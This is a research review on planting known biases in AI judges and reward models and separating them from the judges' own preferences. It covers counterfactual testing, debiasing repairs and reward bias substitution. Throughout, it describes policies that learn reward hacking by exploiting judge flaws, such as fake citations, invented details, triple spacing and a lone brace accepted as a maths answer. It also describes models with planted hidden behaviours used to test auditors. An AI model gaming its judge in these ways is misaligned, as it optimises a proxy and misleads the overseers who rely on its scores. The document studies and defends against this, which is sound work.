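# Separating a planted judge bias from the judge's own biases

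## What a planted judge bias is and why the judge's own preferences obscure it

A planted judge bias is a preference that researchers deliberately add to an AI judge so that they know at least one of its flaws exactly. A judge is a model that scores or compares answers. Some judges are ordinary language models with a grading prompt. Others are reward models, which developers train to score answers numerically, using records of which answers people preferred. Developers use judges to train other models, called policies, on tasks such as medical advice or creative writing, where no simple program can check the answer.

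Every judge already has preferences before anyone plants a bias in it. It may score long answers higher than equally good short ones, or confident answers higher than hedged ones. If a policy trained on the judge's scores then develops an odd behavior, the cause may be the planted bias, the older preferences, or both. Few studies have tried to separate these causes directly.

### How scores train a policy

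In each round of reinforcement learning, the policy writes several answers to a prompt, the judge scores them, and the training algorithm makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. A common algorithm, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), compares each answer's score with the average for its group and reinforces only the answers that score above it.

A judge's score often combines many small verdicts. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), each prompt has a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria. The judge marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the score is the weighted share of criteria met, from 0 to 1.

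Many developers also subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, with a weight β. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, restate a standard result about the best possible policy under such a penalty:

trained probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × exp(score / β)

If the starting model was equally likely to write two answers and one scores half a point higher, the ideal trained policy with β at 0.25 writes the higher-scoring answer about seven times as often as the other. Real training only approximates this ratio. The ratio depends on the size of the score difference, not its source, so half a point for better medical advice changes the policy as much as half a point for a favoured phrase. If an answer gains points from two biases at once, only their sum affects the policy.

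Reward hacking follows from this because the judge's score is a proxy for what the developers want. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines reward hacking as occurring when training shifts a policy towards outputs that maximise the proxy while the true objective gets worse. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

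This can happen without a planted bias. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a policy on medical and science questions with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and checked the policy's answers with a panel of three much stronger models. The judge's scores rose sharply, while the panel's improved far less and then levelled off. Among the criteria that the judge had only just begun to credit, the share that all three panel models rejected rose over training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science.

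### Why anyone would plant a bias

Finding the cause of a reward hack can take months. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes one such search. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the company found that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175%. Some months later, with GPT-5.4, staff traced the habit to a reward signal meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, the signal tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers to the same problem without them. By then, creature words had increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without the Nerdy prompt as in answers with it, although the reward applied only with the prompt, and GPT-5.5 was already in training.

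Suppose a method for finding such preferences automatically were tried on the goblin case. Nobody could have checked its output until the investigation was over. Even then, a report of some other hidden preference would be hard to check, because no one has a full list of what the rewards favoured.

Planting a flaw gives researchers a known answer to check a detector's findings against. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues built 56 models for *AuditBench* (2026), each with one of 14 hidden behaviours such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty. An AI investigator questions a model and submits ten guesses, and a classifier checks whether any of them matches. *Distill to Detect* (2026) has a stricter rule. If the planted preference is for owls, the detector must name owls, and finding only that the model likes animals counts as a failure. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) plants known opportunities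 to cheat in tasks, so that a program can check whether a model took them.

In the first two of these projects, the researchers train the flaw into the model. Planting it in the judge moves the intervention one step earlier, so the policy has to discover the judge's preference during training, as it would in a case like the goblins. This makes the test more realistic, but the experimenter now controls only the incentive and not the resulting behaviour.

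### What a planted judge's score contains

A natural bias is a preference that the base judge (the judge before planting) has for a feature that does not make the answer better. *BiasReducer* (2026) lists length, formatting, confidence and agreement with the user among the features that reward models can favour over correctness. Nobody chose these preferences, and *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) links some of them to accidental patterns in the training data. Others predate reward-model training. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traces differences between reward models built on Llama and on Gemma to the language models they were built on.

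Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, who built a controlled test environment called CHERRL, write a judge's score as a sum:

base score = true quality + natural biases + noise

The planted judge adds one more term:

planted score = true quality + natural biases + noise + α·b

Here b is 1 if the answer has the planted feature and 0 otherwise, and α is the number of points the feature adds. If α is 0.5 and the feature is a certain closing phrase, an answer with the phrase gets half a point more than the base judge would give it.

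The experimenter knows only the last term, because they chose α and defined b. The base judge returns everything else as a single number, with no breakdown between quality and length. Wang and colleagues call the base judge's score "unbiased", by which they mean only that it contains no planted bonus.

The sum is also a simplification. Natural biases overlap, so the CHERRL equation has one joint term for all of them instead of one for each. When a language model decides whether b is 1 or 0, it can misjudge some answers, so even the known term can contain errors.

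### How a plant and a natural bias get mixed up

The simplest confusion arises when the planted bias repeats one the judge already has. For example, a base judge might give long answers 0.2 points more than equally good short ones. Unaware of this, an experimenter plants a 0.3-point bonus for answers over 300 words, and the policy's typical answer grows from 180 words to 420. The policy trained on a combined incentive of 0.5 points, and its answers might well have grown without the plant. An auditor who reports that the judge rewards length will match the planted answer, but the report would also have been true before planting.

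The two preferences may instead concern different features that tend to occur together, so that **the plant is correlated with a natural bias**. Suppose the experimenter plants a bonus for confident wording, the base judge favours length, and the policy tends to support confident claims with extra sentences. The planted bonus then also makes answers longer, and the judge's existing preference for length also makes them more confident. Such a change in a feature that nobody rewarded on purpose is called spillover.

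There is good experimental evidence for spillover between these two features. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model against a reward model and subtracted points for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the answer. As they raised the penalty, average length fell from 204 tokens to 170. The model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Confidence and accuracy did not change in runs with the penalty set to zero, so the penalty caused the change. Confidence rose as answers got shorter, the reverse of the invented example. One plausible reason is that hedging takes words. An experimenter therefore cannot assume whether the correlation is positive or negative.

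Finally, **the plant may oppose a natural bias**. For example, a base judge might give long answers 0.3 points more, while the plant adds 0.3 points to answers under 150 words. The two roughly cancel, so the policy's answers stay about the same length. Without the plant, the answers would have grown longer, so the plant had a large effect, but an observer who sees no change in length would probably conclude that the policy never found it.

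The same planted bias can oppose one judge's natural bias and repeat another's. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found that an older reward model favoured wordy answers while several newer ones penalised them. A planted preference for brevity would therefore oppose the older model's natural bias and repeat that of the newer ones.

### Having a bias, exploiting it, and exploiting it because of the plant

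The judge has the planted bias by construction. The claims that the policy learned to exploit this bias, and that it does so because of the plant, each need a different kind of evidence.

A policy can fail to learn a bias even when its judge is known to have one. Wang and colleagues planted four kinds of preference in judges for two sets of tasks, which gave eight combinations. No hacking appeared in two of them, the preference for blessing phrases in an instruction-following task and the preference for a special format in a health task. The researchers suspect that answers with these features were too rare in those settings for the policy to discover them during training.

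In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) studied judges that grade mathematics answers and have flaws of their own, such as accepting a lone "{" as a correct solution. Training can reinforce a pattern only when the policy produces it and the judge rewards it, so before training they multiplied the rate at which the policy produced each pattern by the rate at which the judge accepted it. The policy exploited the judge in 12 of their 36 main runs. The pattern with the highest product was the first one exploited in all 12, while the pattern the judge accepted most often was the first in only 6.

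To show that the plant is the cause, an experimenter has to change the judge's preference and nothing else. Yue and Vance (2026) came close to this in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*. They used 750 training questions to train models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". Twelve of those were about capitals of former states that the model already knew. In one comparison, they switched the grader's verdicts on those twelve answers from all accepted to all rejected and left the rest alone. On new questions, the share of former-state capitals that the model knew but refused to give rose from 5% to 90%.

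Their results also show that a policy's behaviour can't be inferred directly from its judge's. With strict judges, one of their models refused most of the former-state capitals that its own judge would have accepted, turning the judge's partial doubt into a near-consistent refusal.

Without a comparison run, the figures from training can show that the planted feature is spreading, but not whether the planted bias is the cause. The average gap between the planted score and the base score equals α times the share of answers with the feature. If α is 0.5 and the gap reaches 0.3, then 60% of answers have the feature. The gap would be the same if a natural bias had produced every one of those answers.

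The same ambiguity affects how detectors are scored. In a CHERRL run with a planted preference for particular words, one detector gave "length optimization" as the mechanism. That looks like a mistake when compared with the planted answer, but it could be a correct finding about an undocumented preference if the base judge also favoured length.

### A policy that grew confident and wordy

Suppose an experimenter adds a bonus for confident wording to a judge's scores and trains a single policy on them. The share of the policy's answers that sound confident rises from 30% before training to 85% after. The average answer also grows from 190 words to 310, although the experimenter didn't plant a preference for length.

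The base judge may already have favoured length, in which case the answers would have grown without the plant. Or the growth may be spillover from the plant, with this policy adding sentences to support its confident claims. The check for confidence could also be at fault, because a long answer has more chances to contain a confident phrase, so the bonus may in effect reward length. The longer answers may also be better, covering more of what the prompt asked. Or the plant may have lengthened the answers a little, and the base judge's preference for length then lengthened them further. Lyu and colleagues saw a related shift in several runs, where the policy moved from the pattern it had exploited first to one that the judge accepted more often. With only one training run, the growth could also be due to chance.

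An auditor examines the policy and reports that its judge rewards length. Whether the report deserves credit depends on which explanation is right, but the finished policy could look the same under any of them.

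## Measuring what the base judge already prefers

Before training any policy, an experimenter can test whether the base judge favours length. The experimenter changes one feature of an answer, such as its length, has the judge score both versions, and repeats this over many prompts. The average difference in score estimates how many points the judge awards for the feature.

### The procedure

The first step is to list candidate features. The list should include the feature the experimenter intends to plant, anything likely to change with it, and preferences that earlier studies found in other judges. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers 12 such preferences in its benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, including length, cited authorities, attractive formatting, assertive wording, flattery and the order of the answers.

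A language model then rewrites answers into counterfactual pairs. Each pair contains two answers to the same prompt that differ, as far as possible, in only one feature. The prompts and the judge's grading instructions should match the planned training run, with the prompts similar and the instructions identical, because the judge's preferences may depend on both.

Next, the judge scores each answer. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, define the strength of a preference as the average difference:

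gap = average of (score with the feature − score without it)

If a judge only picks a winner, the equivalent measure is the share of pairs in which it picks the answer with the feature, where 50% means no preference. If the judge gives scores, both the average gap and this share are worth reporting. The gap is in the same units as α, the planted bonus, so the experimenter can compare the two directly. The share shows how consistent the preference is, since an average gap of 0.1 could mean that every answer gains 0.1 points or that one in ten gains a full point.

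Each gap also needs a 95% confidence interval. If n independent pairs have differences with a standard deviation of s, the interval is roughly the gap ± 1.96·s/√n. With s at 0.2, 100 pairs give a margin of 0.04 points and 400 pairs give 0.02. Several pairs made from the same prompt are not independent, so the experimenter should average their differences before calculating the interval. Shares can also have wide intervals. For a share of 60% over 100 pairs, the interval runs from about 50% to 70%.

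### Why a correlation between length and score is not enough

Checking whether longer answers score higher in an ordinary sample would be easier, but the correlation would mix the effect of length with other differences between the answers. Longer answers may cover more of the question, include more steps, or respond to prompts that need a long answer.

Fein and colleagues ran both kinds of test on the same five reward models. Their edited pairs used school mathematics problems. Each problem had a correct answer of about 171 words, a wrong answer of about 184 words, and a rewrite of the correct answer that added explanation and averaged 477 words. They counted how often each reward model scored the correct answer above the wrong one, first using the short correct answer and then the long one.

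Lengthening the correct answer made the four newer models less accurate. A model from the Allen Institute for AI dropped the most, from 81% to 56%. Yet on RewardBench 2, a general benchmark, the same four models tended to score longer answers higher, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.47. The correlations alone would suggest that all four favour length. The two tests used different prompts, so the models may treat length differently in different tasks, but even then the general correlation would be a poor guide to a training run on mathematics.

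The fifth model, an older one built on DeBERTa, picked the correct answer 50% of the time when the answers had similar lengths, no better than chance. With the lengthened version it picked correctly 84% of the time, apparently because it rewarded the extra words rather than the mathematics.

Correlations that pool many prompts can also mislead, because in training an answer is compared only with other answers to the same prompt. When Fein and colleagues sampled 64 answers per prompt and calculated the correlation within each prompt, its average size across the five models was only about 0.1.

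### When an edit changes more than one feature

Counterfactual pairs have their own weakness, because a rewrite rarely changes only one thing. A language model asked to add a feature will also leave traces of its own style. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* handles this by having the model add the feature and then rewrite the result without it. The judge compares only these two rewrites, so both answers carry the rewriter's style.

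Rewriting twice does not help when the intended change itself alters other features. In the paper's example of a length edit, a short sentence about the benefits of exercise becomes a long one that mentions 30 minutes of daily jogging and cortisol levels. The new sentence is longer, more technical and more specific, and a judge might reward any of the three.

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy used rewriters from three companies because a gap that appears with all three is less likely to come from one model's habits. They also checked whether the rewritten answers had the intended feature. More than 90% did for most of the 17 final features, but 77% did for long, multi-sentence bullet points. In another check, a language model that saw only the pairs usually guessed correctly what had changed. These checks catch failed edits but would not necessarily catch a habit that all three rewriters share, such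 as becoming more technical when asked to write more.

A change in length is the most common side effect, and Zhou and colleagues controlled for it in JudgeBiasBench. When testing other features, they kept only pairs in which the worse answer was at most twice as long as the better one. This removes extreme cases but still allows large differences. They also applied the limit before rewriting, so the rewriter could add words afterwards. A simple precaution is to count words, hedges and headings in both versions after the rewrite and report the differences beside the gap.

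### How strong the known preferences are

**Confidence.** When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of correct answers, the reward models ranked them above wrong answers less often, by 23 percentage points on average. The drop ranged from 9 points in the DeBERTa model to 31 in the smallest of the newer models. The preference also depended on the questions. Given a wrong answer with and without the hedge, the Allen Institute model preferred the hedged version in 6% of mathematics pairs but in 63% of pairs from a set of factual questions.

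Large language models acting as judges did much better in *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which tested Claude Opus 4.6, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 26B for seven biases, with 500 examples of each. For the confidence pairs, a language model rewrote wrong answers to sound certain ("It is definitively established that...") and correct answers to sound tentative ("It is possible that..."). For the formatting pairs, it added typeset equations and step headings to wrong mathematics solutions and reduced correct ones to plain text. The judges chose the correct answer in 92% to 99% of the confidence pairs and 91% to 98% of the formatting pairs.

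Despite those results, the judges could still prefer confidence or formatting. The test sets the feature against correctness, so a judge passes whenever it gives correctness more weight. During training, many competing answers will be equally correct, and even a small preference for confident wording could decide which one the algorithm reinforces. Because Yin and colleagues edited both answers, an error could come from a bias toward certainty or against hedging. Their main results do not include accuracy on the same pairs before editing, so for some errors the judge may have been unable to identify the correct answer even without the edits.

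Fake citations were far more effective. On pairs where the wrong answer cited invented studies or institutions, accuracy was 79% for Claude Opus 4.6, 71% for gpt-oss-120b and 51% for Gemma.

**Agreement with the user.** Fein and colleagues kept only questions that each reward model had answered correctly, then added a message in which the user suggested a wrong answer. The models favoured the user's answer in 24% to 63% of cases, depending on the model. The difficulty of the questions cannot explain these errors, because each model had answered the same questions correctly without the suggestion.

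*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* compared judges' choices with the majority vote of three people on each of 100 pairs per feature. Language models acting as judges chose the more flattering answer in about 75% to 85% of pairs, while people chose it in about half. The reward models chose it slightly less often than people did, but they disagreed with the human majority on 41% of pairs, so they were often choosing flattery in different pairs from people.

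**Order.** Reward models usually score one answer at a time, so Fein and colleagues varied the order of multiple-choice options inside the prompt. The standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions of the correct option ranged from less than 1 percentage point to 28.

**The style of particular language models.** They also tested whether reward models favour text that sounds like a particular language model. For 4,800 answers, they correlated the reward with how typical each answer was of each of ten language models compared with the other nine. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, though some reached 0.2 to 0.4. This is weaker evidence than the edited pairs provide, because answers typical of a better model may also be better answers.

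### Why measurements of length bias disagree

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found almost no length bias in 21 language models tested as judges on MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 comparisons between answers to open-ended questions. The correlation between the difference in answer length and the judge's verdict was below 0.011 for every judge and below 0.005 for 17 of them. The paper gives no confidence intervals, but with this many comparisons the sampling error is roughly ±0.04, so none of the values is clearly different from zero and a strong correlation is unlikely.

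The other studies measured different things:

| Study | What the judge compared | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fein and colleagues | Correct and wrong mathematics answers, with the correct one lengthened | Change in accuracy | Up 34 points in one older reward model, down 8 to 25 in four newer ones |
| *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* | Shorter and longer versions of the same answer | Share preferring the longer version | 60% |
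| Zhou and colleagues | Better and worse answers, with the worse one made longer | Correct verdicts that became wrong | 11% to 74% across 18 judges |
| Norman and colleagues | Ordinary answers, unedited | Correlation of length difference and verdict | Below 0.011 for 21 judges |

The two tests whose results seem furthest apart both included Qwen3-8B. Norman and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.001 for this model, while Zhou and colleagues found that 41% of its correct verdicts became wrong after the length edit. The choice of judge therefore cannot explain the whole disagreement.

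The measure probably explains much of it. In unedited data, a judge might reward the extra content in long answers and penalize padding. The two effects could cancel, leaving almost no correlation between length and score even though padding alone would change the score. Edits can also create much larger length differences than ordinary answers have.

The flip rate used by Zhou and colleagues has the opposite problem, because it counts accidental changes as well as bias. One of their reward models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, reversed 288 correct verdicts across the nine tests that applied to it. It also corrected 243 wrong ones, although the edits were meant to push it towards the worse answer. Its overall flip rate of 11% is therefore weak evidence of bias in one direction. Another reward model reversed 639 correct verdicts and corrected only 182 wrong ones, which is much stronger evidence.

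The task also matters, because extra explanation of a simple sum is easy to recognise as padding but may be useful in an open-ended answer. Norman and colleagues also used a single set of grading instructions and switched off or limited the judges' step-by-step reasoning where they could. They warn that the result may not hold for other instructions or tasks.

An experimenter therefore cannot simply subtract a published figure for length bias, because even its direction may be wrong for a particular judge and task. The only reliable figure is one measured on the judge and prompts that the experiment will use.

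### Searching for preferences that nobody listed

A list written in advance contains only features that someone thought of. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy built an automated search for the others and tried it on Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, then the top model on RewardBench 2. It works in a loop:

1. Several language models answer prompts on one topic, and the reward model scores the answers.
2. Another language model looks at the answers and their scores, and proposes features that seem to earn higher rewards.
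3. A rewriter builds counterfactual pairs for each proposed feature. The reward model scores them, and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, says which answer in each pair is better.
4. The program keeps the features that the reward model likes most and the stronger model likes least. A language model proposes variations on these, and the program tests them in the same way.

After several rounds, the researchers tested the surviving features on new prompts with all three rewriters. The search covered 20 topics and produced 17 candidates from 7 of them. Ten passed the final statistical tests for both the reward model and the stronger model.

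One of the reward model's strangest preferences was for answers with three spaces between words. The search found it by accident, after a typing error in a sampled answer led the program to propose spelling mistakes as a feature. Spelling mistakes lowered the reward by 0.40 points, and the next variation, repeated words, lowered it by 0.76. The program then tried extra spacing, which raised the reward by 0.91, and finally triple spaces, which raised it by 0.41. The stronger model preferred the triple-spaced answer in only 3% of pairs. The reward model's preference appeared with most conversational topics, but not all.

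For comparison, Zhou and colleagues used the same reward model on other prompts and found an average difference of 9.15 points between better and worse answers, so the preference for triple spacing is small. The reward model had a larger preference for invented details when users asked about events that had never happened. The researchers' search had shown that invented quotations from officials raised the reward, so they tested invented details more generally. These added 2.5 points, but the stronger model preferred the answers containing them in only 16% of pairs.

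The search also showed that a preference can depend heavily on the prompt. Across a broad mixture of prompts, the reward model favoured bold text but not lists. When users asked how to do everyday tasks, it strongly favoured lists too. A baseline measured only on a broad mixture could miss a preference that matters in a narrower training run.

Automated search can also miss preferences. To test the proposal step, the researchers added known preferences to a reward model's scores, such as a bonus for opening with "Sure" or for using lists. The step could find a preference even with a lot of added noise. It did worse when nearly all or nearly none of the sampled answers had the feature, because there was little to compare. Each condition had only ten trials, so the exact rates are uncertain. But the first round can easily miss a rare feature, and the later variations may never introduce it.

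### When length or structure is part of quality

To tell a natural bias from a preference for real quality, an experimenter needs a standard for what makes an answer better. The studies use three: a known correct answer, the majority judgment of humans, and the judgment of a stronger model.

A judge's bias is easiest to identify on questions with known answers. Fein and colleagues count a judge's sensitivity to length as a fault only when length alone leads it to choose a wrong answer over a correct one. This test works for mathematics and factual questions, but it cannot determine whether a poem or a piece of advice is too long.

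Human majorities cover more tasks. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, judges preferred the more structured version in about 90% of pairs, but the reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs, because people preferred the structured answers too. For vague answers and for jargon, the disagreement was above 50%. However, people can be wrong in the same way as a judge. They may choose a neat list because it looks organised, without checking whether it contains more than a paragraph would. Whether that shared preference counts as quality depends on what the answers are for.

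Using a stronger model is cheaper than asking people, but the results also reflect that model's own preferences. The 17 candidate biases in the automated search included suggesting a mental health professional when a conspiracy theory is causing the user distress, which many people would call good advice. The search also looks only for features that the reward model favors and the stronger model disfavors, so it will miss any bias they share.

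To help tell whether a judge rewards length or content, an experimenter can make three versions of each answer: the original, one with padding, and one with useful detail that adds the same number of words. The judge is probably rewarding content if only the detailed version scores higher than the original, and length if the padded version gains as much. A result in between suggests some of each. The same approach works for structure if the experimenter tests instructions, where a numbered list helps the reader, separately from stories or arguments, where it may not.

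The baseline should include the judge's legitimate preferences as well as its biases, because a judge that rightly rewards useful detail can make answers longer even without a planted bias.

### An example of a baseline table

The figures below are invented. They describe a judge that scores answers from 0 to 1, with 200 to 400 pairs per row. The experimenter plans to plant a bonus for confident wording. The human column gives the share of pairs in which most people preferred the answer with the feature.

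| Feature added | Score gap (95% interval) | People preferring it | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 words of padding | +0.05 (0.03 to 0.07) | 24% | Natural bias |
| 150 words of useful detail | +0.12 (0.10 to 0.14) | 72% | Mostly quality |
| Confident wording | +0.06 (0.04 to 0.08) | 47% | Natural bias |
| Numbered list, instructions | +0.08 (0.05 to 0.11) | 81% | Mostly quality |
| Numbered list, other prompts | +0.01 (−0.02 to 0.04) | 44% | Unclear |
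| Agreement with a user's mistake | +0.09 (0.06 to 0.12) | 12% | Natural bias |
| Repeating the question first (found by search) | +0.04 (0.02 to 0.06) | 31% | Natural bias |

The judge already scores confident answers 0.06 points higher than hedged ones. If the experimenter adds a 0.30-point bonus for confidence, the gap will grow to about 0.36 points.

If the confident versions are also nine words longer on average, the extra length would add about 0.003 points at the rate in the padding row, which explains very little of the 0.06-point gap. The result for lists in other prompts is inconclusive because its interval includes both zero and a gap of 0.04, as large as the one for repeating the question.

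All these gaps come from answers like those the policy writes before training. If training makes the answers twice as long, another 150 words might raise the score by more than 0.05 points, or lower it. The experimenter can check by building new pairs from the trained policy's answers and having the base judge score them.

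## Removing the base judge's biases before planting, and how removal misleads

Once the baseline shows that a judge has natural biases, the experimenter can neutralise the judge by altering it to reduce those biases before planting anything. Alternatively, the experimenter can leave the judge alone and add a base-judge run, which trains a second policy in the same way but without the plant. The natural biases then affect both policies, and the difference between them shows the plant's effect.

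Neutralising looks cleaner because, if the judge no longer favoured confident wording, any growth in confidence during training would seem to come from the plant. It can also reveal an effect that a comparison would miss. If a natural bias alone makes 95% of a policy's answers confident, a planted bonus for confidence can change very little, and policies trained with and without the bonus will look alike.

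In practice, repairs often remove too little or too much. Even an accurate repair for one feature can change how the policy uses others.

### Repairs that adjust the score

A length penalty subtracts a fixed number of points for each character or token:

repaired score = original score − λ × length

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) compared its repair with a length penalty, λ, of 0.001 points per character, which lowers an answer's score by half a point for every extra 500 characters. The experimenter chooses λ, and the method doesn't ensure that it matches the judge's actual preference for length. If λ is too large, the repaired judge penalises length.

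Post-hoc calibration estimates the correction from scored answers. The experimenter fits a smooth curve of score against length, then subtracts from each score the curve's value at that answer's length. A common version, locally weighted regression, calculates each point on the curve from answers of similar length, so the curve can bend to fit a judge that rewards extra length only up to a point. The method assumes that true quality does not depend on length. If longer answers are better on average because they cover more, the curve includes that improvement and the subtraction removes it.

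### Repairs inside the reward model

Fein and colleagues change the reward model's activations, the internal numbers from which it calculates a score. To repair a length bias, they:

1. Give the reward model concise and verbose correct answers to the same questions, and record the final-layer activations at the end of each answer.
2. Subtract the average for the concise answers from the average for the verbose ones. Scaled to length 1, the result is a direction p associated with verbosity, called a probe.
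3. For each new answer with activations h, remove the part that lies along p: h − (p·h)p.
4. Let the reward model calculate its score from what remains.

This narrowed the accuracy gap between concise and verbose correct answers without making the models less accurate on the concise ones. It worked on the older model that favoured length and on the newer ones that penalised it. The newer models' bias against long answers is itself a side effect of their developers curating the training data to remove a preference for length.

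The same method reduced the bias against hedging. It did not work well for agreement with the user or for the style of particular language models, which no single direction seems to capture. An experimenter therefore cannot expect to neutralise every bias in a baseline table this way.

Shinoda and colleagues' method, CIRM, intervenes on individual neurons in the reward model. They took 500 examples from a benchmark and calculated how strongly each neuron's activation correlated with five features: length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text and word overlap with the question. For each feature, they selected the neurons with the most positive and most negative correlations. When the reward model scores a new answer, CIRM replaces those neurons' activations with their median values, so the neurons no longer carry information about the answer. This changes less than 2% of the neurons.

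Three repairs were tested on two reward models, GRM and FsfairX, using the RM-Bench benchmark. The better answer is more stylish in the benchmark's easy pairs, and the worse answer is more stylish in its hard pairs. A judge that ignored style would be about equally accurate on both.

| Repair | GRM, easy / hard | FsfairX, easy / hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% / 46% | 88% / 50% |
| Length penalty | 84% / 51% | 82% / 60% |
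| Calibration | 70% / 67% | 60% / 80% |
| CIRM | 86% / 48% | 89% / 49% |

Calibration brought GRM close to neutral, but it reversed FsfairX's preference, making FsfairX more accurate when the worse answer was the stylish one. FsfairX's overall accuracy stayed at 71.3%, so an experimenter who checked only that figure would have missed the reversal.

CIRM caused the least disruption, which Shinoda and colleagues count in its favour, but it left most of the preference for style in place. They also used FsfairX to label preferred and rejected answers, then trained a Llama model on the labels. Training made the model's answers 20% longer with the unrepaired labels, 19% longer with the CIRM labels and 4% shorter with the length-penalty labels. CIRM may improve a reward model for general use, but these results give little reason to call the repaired model neutral.

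### Repairs by prompting or retraining

A judge that is an ordinary language model can simply be warned about a bias. Yin and colleagues compared two approaches. In the first, the grading prompt describes the bias. In the second, called self-debiasing, the judge decides, critiques its decision for signs of the bias, and decides again.

The best approach depended on the bias. When wrong answers cited invented authorities, the warning raised Gemma's accuracy from 51% to 75%, while self-debiasing raised it to 66%. For wordy answers, self-debiasing raised Gemma's accuracy from 76% to 92%, and the warning lowered it by one percentage point. Warnings about formatting made all three judges worse by two to four examples out of 500.

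Self-debiasing did worse on invented authorities because the critique often failed to identify the bias. Claude Opus 4.6 typically identified the citation as fake and the claim as false, but still judged its original choice unbiased. It corrected 28 of its 106 mistakes through self-debiasing, compared with 62 when given the warning.

Zhou and colleagues retrain the judge instead. They generate worse answers that contain a biasing feature, such as an impressive citation, so that the judge must ignore the feature to choose correctly. They train prompted judges on these examples with reinforcement learning, and reward models with contrastive training, which pushes the score of a good answer above the scores of bad ones. The judges became less biased and kept most of their general accuracy. However, a judge trained on many bad answers with citations could learn to penalize citations, much as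 the newer reward models came to penalize length.

Neither study trained a policy against the repaired judges, so what a policy would learn from them is unknown.

### How removing one bias can redirect a policy to another

Lamparth and colleagues call this problem reward bias substitution: after a repair to one bias, the policy changes its use of another feature that is correlated with the first. They analyse it with an idealised repair. Over a fixed set of test answers, the experimenter finds the weights that best explain the judge's score as a sum of features:

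score = g₁·length + g₂·confidence + … + remainder

The repair subtracts the length term and leaves everything else:

repaired score = score − g₁·length

If the experimenter repeats the fit on the same test answers, the weight on length is now exactly zero and the other weights are unchanged. The repair passes this test by construction, but the policy trains on answers it writes itself, in which length, confidence and quality may be related differently.

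One classifies a repair's effect by comparing a policy trained with the original judge to one trained with the repaired judge. The classification depends on whether true quality changed and whether the average level of any other unwanted feature changed.

| True quality | Other unwanted features unchanged | Another unwanted feature changed |
|---|---|---|
| Better | Successful removal | Contaminated success |
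| Same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Worse | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Overcorrection can occur because the repair subtracted too much or because the feature was partly useful, as length is when it reflects extra content. The classification can also depend on the test answers used to fit the repair. A repair fitted to human preferences and one fitted to a language model's preferences might give different results for the same judge.

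### Why a fixed test set cannot settle the matter

The paper's main theorem is that no score calculated on a fixed test set can reliably distinguish successful removal from contaminated success, substitution or overcorrection, even if the test set includes the true quality of every answer.

The proof builds four cases that look identical on the test set. In each, the judge's score is the sum of length, confidence, and quality, and the repair removes length. The cases differ only in the starting policy, whose long answers may tend to be more confident, better, or worse than its short ones. The table takes the drift penalty β as 1 and gives the changes in standard deviations. For the third case, the proof allows a range of small positive correlations between length and quality, and the table uses 0.25.

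| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful removal |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Without a reward for length, the policy writes shorter answers, and whatever tends to accompany length declines too. Every row has the same judge, repair and test answers, so any test score would be the same in every row.

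The theorem proves that such cases exist but doesn't show that they are common. It also depends on the test answers differing from those the starting policy would write. If the starting policy wrote them, an experimenter who knows β can reweight them to estimate what training would do, though the estimate is poor when training favours answers that the policy rarely wrote at first.

Fixed tests still provide some information. In an experiment the paper cites, Wen and colleagues compared ten reward models trained on data with different amounts of noise. They found a rank correlation of 0.61 between a reward model's benchmark accuracy and the success of the policy trained with it. A benchmark can therefore help an experimenter choose between repairs, but it cannot confirm that a repair worked.

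A companion theorem shows that it is sufficient to measure the true quality and the average level of each unwanted feature in the answers of both trained policies. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since those quantities define the outcomes. The theorem is useful in practice because it shows what an experimenter has to measure.

### A length penalty that made a policy more confident

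The clearest experimental case is the length penalty mentioned earlier. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO against a Skywork reward model, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward per 100 tokens. They ran each setting with four random seeds.

| | Before training | Penalty 0 | Penalty 4 | Penalty 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
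| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy, open-ended questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Accuracy, multiple choice (MMLU) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |

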